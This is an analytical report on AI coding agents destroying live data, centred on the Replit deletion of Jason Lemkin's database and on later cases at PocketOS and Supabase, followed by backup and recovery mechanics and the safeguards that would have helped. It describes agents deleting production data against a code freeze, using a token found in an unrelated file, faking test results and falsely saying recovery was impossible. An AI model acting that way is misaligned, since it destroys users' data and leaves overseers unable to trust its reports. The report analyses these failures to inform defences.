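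The agent's statements after the deletion give more support to the accusation of a cover-up. Lemkin wrote on 18 July that it "hid and lied about it", and its first explanation did leave out the command it later said it had run. The claim about the tests is harder to judge. The agent may have reported a pass when the tests had failed or had never been run. The tests may also have passed despite the deletion. Earlier that week, the agent had filled in test results with fixed values, and a test built that way passes whatever is in the database. Many unit tests also use their own sample records, so they can correctly pass while the live data is missing. Lemkin published no test output that would show which of these happened.

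### The confession

The agent's confession became the most quoted part of the episode. It called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment", said that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity at 95 out of 100. It made each of these statements in response to Lemkin's questions.

Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin's main question: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Answering "yes" meant accepting that the agent had deleted the database, that it lacked permission and that a freeze was in force, and the agent could repeat all three claims without any information of its own. Lemkin then asked for a severity score, and the agent gave the 95. When he pressed for reasons, it gave the line about panic.

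Answers to leading questions can be true. Masad later confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. The problem is that an agent inclined to agree with an angry user may also accept a false accusation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent says yes to 95 per cent of true accusations and 60 per cent of false ones, and that a user starts out thinking an accusation is as likely to be true as false. After a yes, the probability that it is true is

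0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

so the user has learned little. If a neutral question such as "Which commands changed the database today?" cut the false admissions to 10 per cent, the same calculation would give about 0.90.

Parts of the confession deserve more trust than others. The agent could have copied the rule about showing changes first from `replit.md`. If the record of its commands was still in the text the model was working from, it could also have read there that it had run `npm run db:push`. But that record would not include a motive, so the model had to generate one, and people often say they panicked when explaining why they hastily broke a rule. Torsten Volk, the analyst TechTarget consulted, said that such a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". The models behind later deletions have produced similar confessions, which also suggests that the wording depends more on the situation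 than on what caused each deletion.

The agent also said in its confession that it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been using Replit for only about a week. It told him, in a passage that Runtime quotes, "You had protection in place specifically to prevent this," but his freeze gave him no such protection. Both errors make the offence sound worse and match how strongly he felt about it, as one would expect from text written to satisfy an accuser.

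The agent's score of 95 is the least informative part of its account. Nobody had defined the scale, and the agent was rating a loss that it wrongly described as permanent.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued in *Do not yell at the language model* that this kind of questioning also does harm. He wrote that a language model continues the conversation it is given, so a chat full of admitted blunders makes further blunders more likely. He recommended correcting the mistake plainly and moving on, starting a new conversation, or going back to the point just before the mistake. Goedecke offered no measurements. He inferred from Lemkin's posts, "reading between the lines", that Lemkin had pressed the agent until it said it had made everything up. Lemkin gave similar advice after his ten days of vibe coding. According to SaaStr, he said on the same podcast that users should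 start a new agent after three requests, because by then it "goes off the rails".

### Deceit or invention

Lemkin's harshest claim was that the agent had lied on purpose. His evidence was that the agent had said so, which is weak evidence because, if the agent readily made false statements, this might be another one. Cybernews printed the remark in a story about the deletion, but Lemkin was talking about the weekend of 12 and 13 July, so it is not evidence about the deletion or the rollback.

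He soon softened this. In the later podcast, he blamed the underlying model, Claude, which he called "a heat-seeking missile to make you happy". He first said that it lies, then corrected himself: "Or more accurately, it speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up." He came close to saying that the model invents things without meaning to deceive. But he had not fully given up his first view, because in the same conversation he said that an agent will lie about why it changed a database and hide the change.

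Replit explained only the agent's false claim about recovery, not its other false statements that week. Masad said that the agent lacked the company's internal documentation. SFist reported that Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination", which makes the similar report in Leo's Lightbulbs more credible. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that lacks a fact may make one up.

To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to say something one believes to be false in order to mislead. Whether a language model has beliefs in that sense is disputed, but there is a practical version of the question, which is whether the correct information was available to the model when it generated the false statement. Replit's records could have gone some way towards answering it:

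- For the unit tests, the log would show whether the agent ran them and what came back. A message saying "all passed" after a result of "three failed" would point towards deceit. If the agent never ran them, it made the result up. If the tests contained fixed values, the message was accurate and the fault was in the tests.
- For the rollback, the log would show whether the agent had looked up the project's saved versions before it said that they were gone.
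- For the invented people, any reasoning text that the model wrote before acting might show whether it meant them as sample data or as a way of satisfying Lemkin.

Replit could also have rerun the conversation many times, changing one thing at a time. If the agent stopped making the false claim about recovery once it had the documentation, ignorance would be the likely cause. If the claim persisted, or appeared only when the truth would get the agent into trouble, Lemkin's first reading would be much more plausible.

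Even without those records, the false statements differ in whether they helped the agent. The fake test results and substitute algorithm made its work look finished, so they at least fit a motive to deceive. The false claim that recovery was impossible harmed Lemkin the most, and it is the hardest to explain as self-serving because it made the agent's mistake look worse. An agent trying to play down the mistake would have told him, truthfully, that a rollback would fix everything. The agent seems to have made up a plausible answer.

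The fake test results are harder to classify. A model may learn in training that work that looks finished is rewarded, and then produce such work without anything like a plan to mislead. When Anthropic released the two models that Lemkin's agent used, it wrote in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that they were 65 per cent less likely than an earlier model to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. Anthropic therefore knew about this kind of behaviour two months before the deletion and had reduced but not eliminated it.

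### What researchers have found

Research gives good reasons not to take a model's account of itself at face value. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The Replit agent's statement "I panicked" may likewise be a common explanation for that kind of mistake rather than a description of what happened inside the model.

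A model's written reasoning is also incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. So even if Replit had published the agent's reasoning from 17 July and it contained no plan to deceive, the agent could still have had one.

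OpenAI has tried to train models to give better accounts of their own conduct. According to MIT Technology Review, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, the model reports on its own work and usually admits misconduct. It writes this "confession" after its main answer, and OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

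That is much better than Lemkin's experience would suggest, but the two kinds of confession are very different. OpenAI's model gets the same neutral request after every task, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and researchers can compare its answer with what it did. As far as anyone has disclosed, Lemkin's agent had no such training, and it confessed to a user who had already decided what had happened.

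Other tests measure how often models falsely claim success. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from coding tasks that were impossible to complete, where an honest model should report that it failed. Its earlier model o3 responded deceptively in 47.4 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 in 16.5 per cent. These rates are far higher than a user would see on ordinary work, because every task in the test was impossible. But a beginner can unknowingly ask an agent for something it cannot build, and Lemkin may have done so several times a day.

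The problem persisted in late 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Leaving out an obstacle is less blatant than inventing 4,000 people, but it similarly leaves the user with work that looks complete and no warning that part of it is missing. Fewer improper actions evidently do not guarantee better reporting, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model would be wise to test the two separately.

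### What access to the documentation could fix

Masad's remedy was to make the agent search Replit's documentation before answering. The search adds the relevant passage to the text the model works from, which makes the model much more likely to describe a feature correctly. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, already contained a suitable passage. If the agent had retrieved it on 18 July, it would probably have told Lemkin to try a rollback, and he would not have believed that his records were lost.

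Even for this failure, the remedy is only partial. Documentation describes how the product works in general, but the agent had also claimed that it had destroyed every saved version of Lemkin's database. Ignorance of the rollback feature might explain a false claim that the feature did not exist, but not a report of a specific act of destruction that never took place. To answer correctly, the agent would have had to check the project's own list of checkpoints.

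The agent's other false outputs concerned which executives were real, whether a test had passed and whether its algorithm did the work Lemkin wanted. The agent could not have looked these up in a manual for Replit's product. A user can check them only against something the agent did not write, such as the test program's output or the source of the contact records. Replit would have to supply that check for a customer who cannot read code, for example by displaying test results directly from the program that ran them instead of through the agent's summary.

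Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have "challenged" the agent's statement about the rollback and found out that it was wrong. Challenging it in the chat would have been unreliable, since the agent tended to agree with him when pressed. He learned that the statement was wrong by trying the rollback anyway.

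## Backups, checkpoints and restoring lost data

Lemkin's rollback worked because older versions of his database had survived the deletion. Neon, the company that hosted Replit's databases, kept those versions in its own storage for several days, even if a command emptied the tables the app was using.

### What Replit could restore in July 2025

In a spring 2025 post about security, Replit advertised "7-day database version history". On 16 May, it added previews, which let users see earlier versions of their app. Soto (2025) explained in *Replit App History*, on Neon's blog, that Replit could already roll back a project's code, and that each checkpoint, the snapshot that the agent saves automatically as it works, now also covered the database. When Lemkin's agent told him that rollback did not work for databases, it may have been repeating something that had been true a few months earlier.

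Neon uses a technique called copy-on-write. When a program changes or deletes a record, Neon stores the change separately and keeps the old version, typically for up to seven days. It can then create a branch, a working database that points to the versions that were current at a chosen moment. Because Neon doesn't have to copy all the data, even a branch of a large database is ready almost at once.

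When a user previewed a checkpoint from, for example, three days earlier, Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database from that moment and connected it to a temporary version of the app running the checkpoint's code. The user could try the old version without affecting the current one. If the user then rolled back, Replit replaced the app's current database with the branch.

Lemkin most likely got his records back this way. LatestLY dates his post about the successful rollback to 18 July and The Register dates it to 19 July, so the records were probably missing for no more than a day or two. The published accounts don't specify which checkpoint he chose or how much work on the app he lost by restoring it. His data suited a rollback because a list of business contacts changes little in a few hours and no customers were adding to it.

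The seven-day history also limited the time available for recovery. If the agent deleted the records on 17 July, Neon might have started discarding the old versions around 24 July. SaaStr wrote that the agent's false statement "nearly prevented data recovery". A user who believed it and spent the next week rebuilding the database by hand could have permanently lost the original records.

### How checkpoints and rollback work now

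The agent decides when to save a checkpoint. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, it saves one after finishing a feature, reaching a milestone or testing a change, and before trying to fix a critical fault. Each checkpoint contains the project's files, installed packages and settings, the conversation with the agent, and the contents of the development database.

To roll back, the user selects "Rollback here" beside a checkpoint and confirms. A user who has gone back too far can roll forward to a later checkpoint, but once the user makes new changes, those later checkpoints become a separate line of history.

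A rollback also resets the agent's memory, erasing its record of the mistake being undone and of any warning the user gave afterwards. A user who rolls back a deletion should therefore repeat the warning.

Replit has changed whether a rollback includes the database. The guide that The Stack quoted in July 2025 listed database changes among what a rollback undid. By June 2026, a rollback left the database unchanged unless the user selected "Database" under "Additional rollback options". Replit's *Data recovery* still included the instruction to select it in July 2026. By December 2026, every rollback restored the development database along with the code, and the confirmation window listed both.

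The current default, which rolls back the development database along with the code, makes sense for test data. If the agent has added a column to a table and the user rolls back only the code, the old code may not work with the new table. But an unpublished app may have real records in its development database. If its owner rolls back to undo a change to a page's design, any records added since the checkpoint are also lost.

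A rollback never changes the production database, and this was also true under the 2026 rules that left the database out of rollbacks by default. The feature that restored Lemkin's data would therefore not restore the live data of a published app today. It would still work for an unpublished app like his, but less precisely. Since Replit moved development databases from Neon to its own system, Helium, it can return them only to a checkpoint, rather than to any moment in the retention window.

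### Restoring the production database

Production databases still run on Neon, according to Replit's *Production Databases*, and have their own recovery tool, point-in-time restore. It returns the live data to its state at any second within a retention window, even if the agent saved no checkpoint.

Replit turns on point-in-time restore for every new production database, with a window of seven days. The owner can shorten the window to as little as six hours or disable the feature. Customers on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend it to 28 days. Longer windows cost more because they use more storage, so owners have a reason to choose shorter ones. With a six-hour window, if faulty code deletes records at two in the morning and the owner notices at nine, the history from before the deletion has already expired, and extending the window does not bring it back.

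Seven days is usually long enough to notice a deletion that empties an app, because somebody will complain. Wrong data that looks plausible may take longer to notice. If faulty code replaced customers' addresses with invented ones, for example, the owner would have only a week to discover the error before the originals expired.

Before restoring anything, the owner can view the database as it was at an earlier time. The view is read-only, so it cannot change the data. It can fail if somebody has changed the database's password since that time, which is a problem because changing the password is a sensible response when an agent has obtained it.

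Restoring replaces the live data, and the owner can then restore to an earlier point but not a later one. An owner who is unsure which point to choose is therefore better off trying the latest plausible one first.

On 4 September 2026, Replit added scheduled backups, which save a complete copy of the production database each day around midnight. The owner has to turn them on and needs a paid plan. The Core plan keeps the copies for seven days, and more expensive plans keep them for up to 28. Scheduled backups usually cost less than a long point-in-time window, but restoring from one can lose up to a day of records. Replit skips the backups while a database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without use. Restoring a backup does not delete the current data, but only Replit's support staff can bring that data back.

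When a whole production database is removed, Replit disables access to it immediately but waits seven days before deleting it permanently. During that time, only Replit support can recover it, at the owner's request. Paying for a 28-day restore window does not extend the seven days.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up figures. A booking app has 1,200 customers in its production database at 14:00, when the agent saves a checkpoint. Another 30 customers sign up by 16:29. At 16:30 the owner publishes a new version whose faulty clean-up routine deletes every customer record. Five more people sign up before the owner notices at 17:00. Replit's latest scheduled backup dates from midnight, when the app had 1,180 customers.

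Altogether, 1,235 people have signed up. The table shows how many of them the live database would contain after each possible response.

| What the owner does at 17:00 | Customers in the live database | Customers missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rolls back to the 14:00 checkpoint | 5 | 1,230 |
| Restores production to 14:00 | 1,200 | 35 |
| Restores production to 16:29 | 1,230 | 5 |
| Restores the midnight backup | 1,180 | 55 |

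The rollback recovers no customer records because it changes only the code and the development database. An owner who remembers Lemkin's story would probably try it first, see that the app still has only five customers, and might conclude that the rest are gone.

Restoring to 14:00 recovers most of the data but loses the records of the 30 people who signed up that afternoon. Restoring to 16:29 keeps those records. Both options lose the records of the five people who signed up after the deletion, unless the owner first copies their details out of the database panel. If any of the missing customers had paid through an outside payment company, the charge would still exist, but the app would have no record of the booking.

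An earlier restore point is sometimes better. If the agent's code had been saving wrong phone numbers since 14:10, a restore to 16:29 would bring back the wrong numbers along with the 30 customers. The owner could check for such errors in the read-only history view before restoring.

To return an app and its data to the same moment, Replit advises users to restore the database, then roll back the code, then publish. In this example, the faulty version stays live during the first two steps, so its clean-up routine could run again and delete the restored customer records. Publishing the old code before restoring the database would be safer here, unless the new version had also changed the database's structure.

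### Masad's "one-click restore"

Three days after the deletion, Masad reassured users that Replit had "a one-click restore for your entire project state". This was broadly true for Lemkin, because a single rollback returned both the data and the code to an earlier checkpoint.

Rolling back was also riskier than Masad made it sound. In July 2025, each app had one database, so a rollback discarded whatever customers had added since the checkpoint, whether or not the agent had damaged any data. An owner who rolled back a busy live app to fix a broken button could have erased a morning's orders.

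In late 2026, the phrase is still accurate for an unpublished project, where one rollback covers everything the project contains, but no longer for a published app. To return a published app and its live data to an earlier moment, the owner has to restore the database, roll back the app and publish it again, matching the restore and rollback times by hand.

So the separation that Masad announced in the same post made complete recovery more laborious. The change is still worthwhile, because an owner can now undo bad code without losing new customer records and restore deleted records without losing recent work on the app. But the term "one-click" gave users a simple understanding of recovery that is now wrong in the most important cases, and a panicking beginner is unlikely to work out the new rules without help.

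### Keeping backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup offers little protection against a misbehaving agent if the agent can delete it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by lifeof_jer, describes a later case in which an agent erased a company's production database and its backups with a single request to the hosting provider.

Lemkin's agent could destroy every record in his database, but Neon, whose customer was Replit rather than Lemkin, kept the old versions in its storage. A command that changes tables, such as the one the agent said it had run, cannot alter those versions. This is probably why the agent's claim to have destroyed every version of the database was false. Neon's storage design provided this protection even though neither Lemkin nor the agent had information about it.

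The present arrangement keeps most of this advantage. The agent has read-only access to live data, and only people who can edit the database can restore it. The seven-day wait before a removed database is permanently deleted is especially useful, because recovery goes through support staff whom the agent does not control. The retention setting is weaker, because anyone who can change it could disable point-in-time restore, including an owner following an agent's bad advice about saving money. Replit could apply the same seven-day delay to this setting, giving the owner time to reconsider before a shorter window takes effect.

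Replit or its suppliers hold all of these copies. An owner who wants protection against losing the account, or against damage that nobody notices for a month, needs to export a copy and keep it elsewhere. The owner should also try restoring that copy once, since GitLab didn't discover that its regular backups had been failing until it needed them in 2017.

### Finding the backup without asking the agent

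Although good backups existed, Lemkin spent a night believing that his data was gone because he asked the agent about them and it gave him a wrong answer. SaaStr later concluded that companies need recovery procedures "that don't rely on AI system knowledge".

The previews Replit launched in May 2025 ran an old checkpoint with its old data, so Lemkin could in principle have opened one from before the deletion and seen his contacts without changing anything. He evidently didn't know to look there, and the agent gave him no reason to try.

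Three weeks after the deletion, Replit's *August 8, 2025* (2025) announced "smart rollback suggestions", which recommend when to roll back. This was a sensible addition because users no longer had to think of rolling back themselves. But the announcement refers to rolling back code, and such a suggestion would now mislead the owner of a published app that had lost live data.

Other customers have learned only by chance that Replit had backups of their data. In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, a user whose tables appeared to be empty warned others to keep their own copies, and another user replied that Replit kept point-in-time backups.

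The read-only history view is the best answer so far, because it lets an owner see the missing records directly instead of having to decide whether to believe a message about them. But it is several menus deep, under the production database's advanced settings. Replit could make it much easier to find by showing a notice outside the chat whenever a table suddenly loses most of its rows. The notice could include the last time the table was full and a link to view it as it was then.

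## Whether the same safeguards would have stopped later deletions

Agents outside Replit have also deleted live data since July 2025. Of Replit's remedies, read-only access would have helped most in those cases. Separate databases would have helped less than Masad implied with the word "categorically", because the company with the best-documented loss already had a separate test environment.

### PocketOS, April 2026

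An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases.

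According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage on which Railway keeps a database. That required a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

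The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same request, so the trigger is much better established than in Lemkin's case. Smith (2026) later wrote, wrongly, in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent had found an "AWS key", meaning a key to Amazon's hosting service. Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token, and the request went to Railway's address.

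The agent apparently mistook the volume for a test one. When Crane questioned it, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, but this part is consistent with the task it was doing. It is unclear whether the agent picked the wrong volume or whether staging and production shared one. If they shared one, PocketOS had not fully separated the two environments.

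The agent also agreed that it had broken a standing rule against destructive "git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. Crane took the confession as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules, but the wording of this rule was part of the problem.

Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest copy he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect their cars.

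Railway recovered the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quoted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as confirming that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. But Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, about two days before the recovery.

Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab said the agent's request had also made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on Railway's website, but he did not say which copy Railway had used for the recovery. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so accounts that still cite it to say all recent data was lost are out of date.

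### Why nothing stopped the request

When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, a delay Abdelwahab had described in an earlier engineering post. The agent used an older API, which deleted the volume immediately.

In the Railway help thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked about a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data. A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions on the website. Crane, whose post drew more than 6.8 million views, got his data back from backups. If Railway also had a disaster backup of the earlier customer's volume, the employee's reply was badly misleading.

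Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the older route. In August 2026, a customer complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that a volume was still there after every attempt to remove it. Railway's support bot answered that the customer had to wait 48 hours and that staff could not shorten the delay. This is inconvenient for customers who want to remove a volume, but it is good evidence that the fix works.

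Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the setup steps did not make it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest path had given this token more access than the work required. Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which commands it authorizes. A token for managing the live service's domains would have had to work in production, where it could presumably still have been used to delete the volume.

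Cursor could also have stopped the request, which the agent sent as a terminal command. In its 2025 documentation, Cursor said that a person had to approve every such command unless the user chose otherwise, and advised against letting the agent run everything without approval. The default was the same in a June 2026 copy of the documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), in which Cursor called its looser settings "best-effort guardrails". So either somebody approved the deletion or a setting allowed it without approval. Crane did not explain which, and this is the most important gap in his account.

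### A live database used as scratch space

In July 2026, a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website within ten minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates this to 28 July and lists three reports, but they all appear to come from that one user, so the evidence is weaker than for the previous case.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the user was reworking the site's comparison pages. The agent had a direct connection to the live database at Supabase and permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a schema.

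For this comparison, Prisma replays an app's past migrations in a scratch database, called a shadow database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

The user lost the contents of all 22 tables, including nearly 130 entries about software tools and the site's users and reviews. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from outdated migrations, but two tables were missing because those migrations had never included them. The missing tables make the report more credible, since the mistake would produce that result and it would be an odd detail to invent. Much of the content was recovered from backups and other sources, but the user had to rebuild part of the site.

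The agent did better than Lemkin's in one respect. Antipov reports that it stopped to check for damage and then told the user, apparently unprompted, that it had destroyed the database.

Prisma responded on 30 July. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes what is evidently the same case and argues that such losses are "tool failures". Madden admitted that older versions of Prisma suggested a command that wipes the whole database whenever they could not proceed. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked agents from running its most destructive commands until a person consents. But it empties a shadow database without asking for consent, because that database is supposed to be disposable. Prisma 8 does not use a shadow database.

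Madden was promoting Prisma 8 and so had a commercial reason to blame older tools. The argument is still largely right about the July case, because a person who pasted the wrong address would have lost the same data. It fits the PocketOS case less well, because the agent there searched for a key and used it for something its owner had never intended, and a safer database tool would not have been involved.

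### Files and cloud servers

The evidence for the September 2026 case is a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At about 468 files a second, a person watching the screen could have saved only some of them.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives a plausible cause. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder. A program that deletes a junction carelessly can follow the link and delete the files in the other folder. The command may therefore have named a folder that the developer could safely lose. Outsiders can't check this without the original post or a log.

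The case of DataTalksClub, a course platform, is better sourced because its owner described the loss publicly. In a post quoted in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, the owner wrote that Claude Code had used a Terraform command to delete the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Terraform is a program that creates and removes servers and databases to match a written description. The automated snapshots were lost too.

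### The safeguards against the cases

The table applies four safeguards to each case. The first three try to prevent a deletion and the last limits the loss.

| Case | Separate databases | Read-only access | Approval of destructive commands | Backups out of the agent's reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | No. Staging was separate, but the token worked in production | Would have stopped it, if it covered every token the agent could find | Would probably have stopped it | Limited the loss, after about two days |
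| Supabase, July 2026 | Would have stopped it, if the agent had only the test database's address | Would have stopped it | Doubtful, because the command looked harmless | Limited the loss in part |
| 48,218 files | No effect on files | No effect, unless it covered files too | Doubtful, if a junction hid the real target | Would have limited the loss |
| DataTalksClub | Only if the agent's login could not reach production | Would have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | Would have limited the loss; the automated snapshots did not survive |

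Separating databases protects live data only if the agent's logins are separate too, as they are on Replit. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could read a file containing a key to production.

Requiring approval helps only if the user can see the danger. A programmer would understand a request called `volumeDelete`, but couldn't tell from the volume's ID that it holds a company's bookings. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and asks for confirmation. `prisma migrate diff` sounds like a request to compare two things, and even a careful reader could miss that one of the addresses was wrong. Antipov recommends requiring approval for every `prisma migrate` command, which would have paused the agent, but the user might well have approved the command anyway.

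Who gives the approval also matters. Madden describes a case in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables, because the project's settings pointed to production. Database tools often print a warning that names the option for skipping it, such as `--accept-data-loss`, and an agent trying to finish its job can add that option. Crane therefore wanted confirmation by text message or email, which an agent could not complete alone.

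Replit's temporary copy for testing migrations has the same purpose as Prisma's shadow database. But Replit makes the copy itself, so neither the user nor the agent can enter the wrong database address. The July case illustrates this advantage of Replit's design.

None of the database safeguards would have protected the 48,218 files. They also wouldn't have helped in the incident described in an August Tom's Hardware report, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, in which an agent mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it. On a developer's own computer, the equivalent of Replit's database separation is to confine the agent to one folder and have the operating system block its access to everything else.

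### Why these cases give no failure rate

These are cases that became news, so they cannot show how often agents delete live data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects far more cases, 188 in total, of damage without any attacker. Calculating a rate would also require the number of jobs agents had done. With made-up totals, 188 losses would be about one in 53,000 if agents had done ten million jobs, and about one in 53 million if they had done ten billion.

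The real total is certainly large. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reported in December that agents create 60 per cent of Supabase's new databases. Presumably, most of these don't appear in Reddit posts about data loss in a given week. But many owners who lose data never post about it, and some may not realise that an agent was responsible. Benchmark tests of overeager agents come closer to providing a rate, though not one for ordinary work.

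The cases are also a poor basis for comparing models. Claude was running in all four cases in the table, but it is popular for coding, so one would expect it to appear often. A user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported in *Critical Bug Report* that the agent had wiped a Supabase database while running Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the agent's output, it had been trying to reset an administrator's password.

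A handful of cases can show that a particular kind of failure is possible and which safeguard would have interrupted it. That alone is useful to a company designing an agent, but a database owner deciding how much to spend on protection would also want to know how often the failure happens.

### Why Replit can enforce more than most companies

Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, Railway provided the hosting, and PocketOS managed its own tokens. Leib's report for ABC News mistakenly described Cursor as Railway's own code editor. If that had been true, a single company could have decided which keys the agent could use.

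Railway received a valid token and, as Abdelwahab explained, treated the request like one from any automated script. It could not reliably tell that an agent had sent the request, or that Crane had created the token to manage domains. Cursor could ask a person to approve the command, but it could not control what Railway would accept. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits must be in the systems that receive its commands.

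Replit supplies the agent, the hosting and, through Neon, the production database, so it decides both which login the agent gets and which commands the database rejects. Its customers do not have to design or understand this arrangement.

That control covers only the keys Replit issues. If a Replit customer saved a token like Crane's in a project file, the agent could presumably use it to delete a volume at Railway, and Replit's read-only access would not stop it. Replit's separation of databases might therefore not have prevented the loss at PocketOS.

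One advantage of having separate companies provide the agent and the hosting is that a fix can protect more people. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to requests from any agent, while Replit's safeguards only protect data on Replit.

Other companies are starting to offer parts of what Replit has. Railway promotes a connection for AI tools that uses short-lived tokens and reaches only the projects the customer chooses, so no permanent key has to sit in a file. Prisma has announced a service that will try migrations on a copy of the live database and then run them for the customer, so neither the developer nor the agent would need permission to change the live database directly. This is close to Replit's publishing process, but customers would have to choose it and then remove the old keys. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that already holds the keys to a database.

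### What the vendors disclosed

Railway explained its incident better than Replit explained its own. Abdelwahab's post appeared on Tuesday 28 April, four days after the deletion. It includes the exact request and explains why Railway's system accepted it, why the backups seemed to be missing and what Railway had changed. Replit has never published the command that emptied Lemkin's database or explained what led to it.

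The post still falls short of a full postmortem. It has no timeline, and it does not explain why Crane waited two days for data that Railway had all along. It also leaves out the customer who had asked about a deleted volume earlier that month. Much of the second half advertises Railway's products.

Abdelwahab also promised too much, writing that "this issue can't happen moving forward". The delay only covers the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with a login to the database could still delete every record in it, as happened at Supabase in July, without deleting the volume. Masad's "categorically" was also true of fewer cases than it seemed to cover.

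The two chief executives differed most over blame. Masad called the deletion of Lemkin's data unacceptable and did not criticise him. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions, which puts most of the fault on Crane's side, although he also acknowledged that the older route had lacked the delay. Crane wrote that he was appalled by Railway's response, but after it recovered his data he praised its service and proposed working together to improve its tools.

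Railway also finished its main fix in days, while some Replit customers waited months for separate databases. The comparison is a little unfair to Replit, which had to move live data for many apps, while Railway only had to extend a delay it had already built.

Cursor and Anthropic disclosed much less. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted after the recovery that neither had made a statement about its part in the deletion. ABC News had asked both for comment, and Anthropic had not replied to Live Science when Live Science updated its article. Cursor had been more open in December 2025, when, according to Crane, a team member acknowledged a "critical bug" in its Plan Mode after an agent ran commands despite being told not to run anything.

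Anthropic has not said how much of the fault lay in the model, and neither did Replit in 2025. Anthropic is well placed to investigate, since its models were running in all four cases in the table and in Lemkin's. It could rerun the PocketOS job many times and count how often a model uses a key that it was never given for the task. Railway and Cursor could each block one way of deleting data, but only a change to the model would make an agent less likely to try another.
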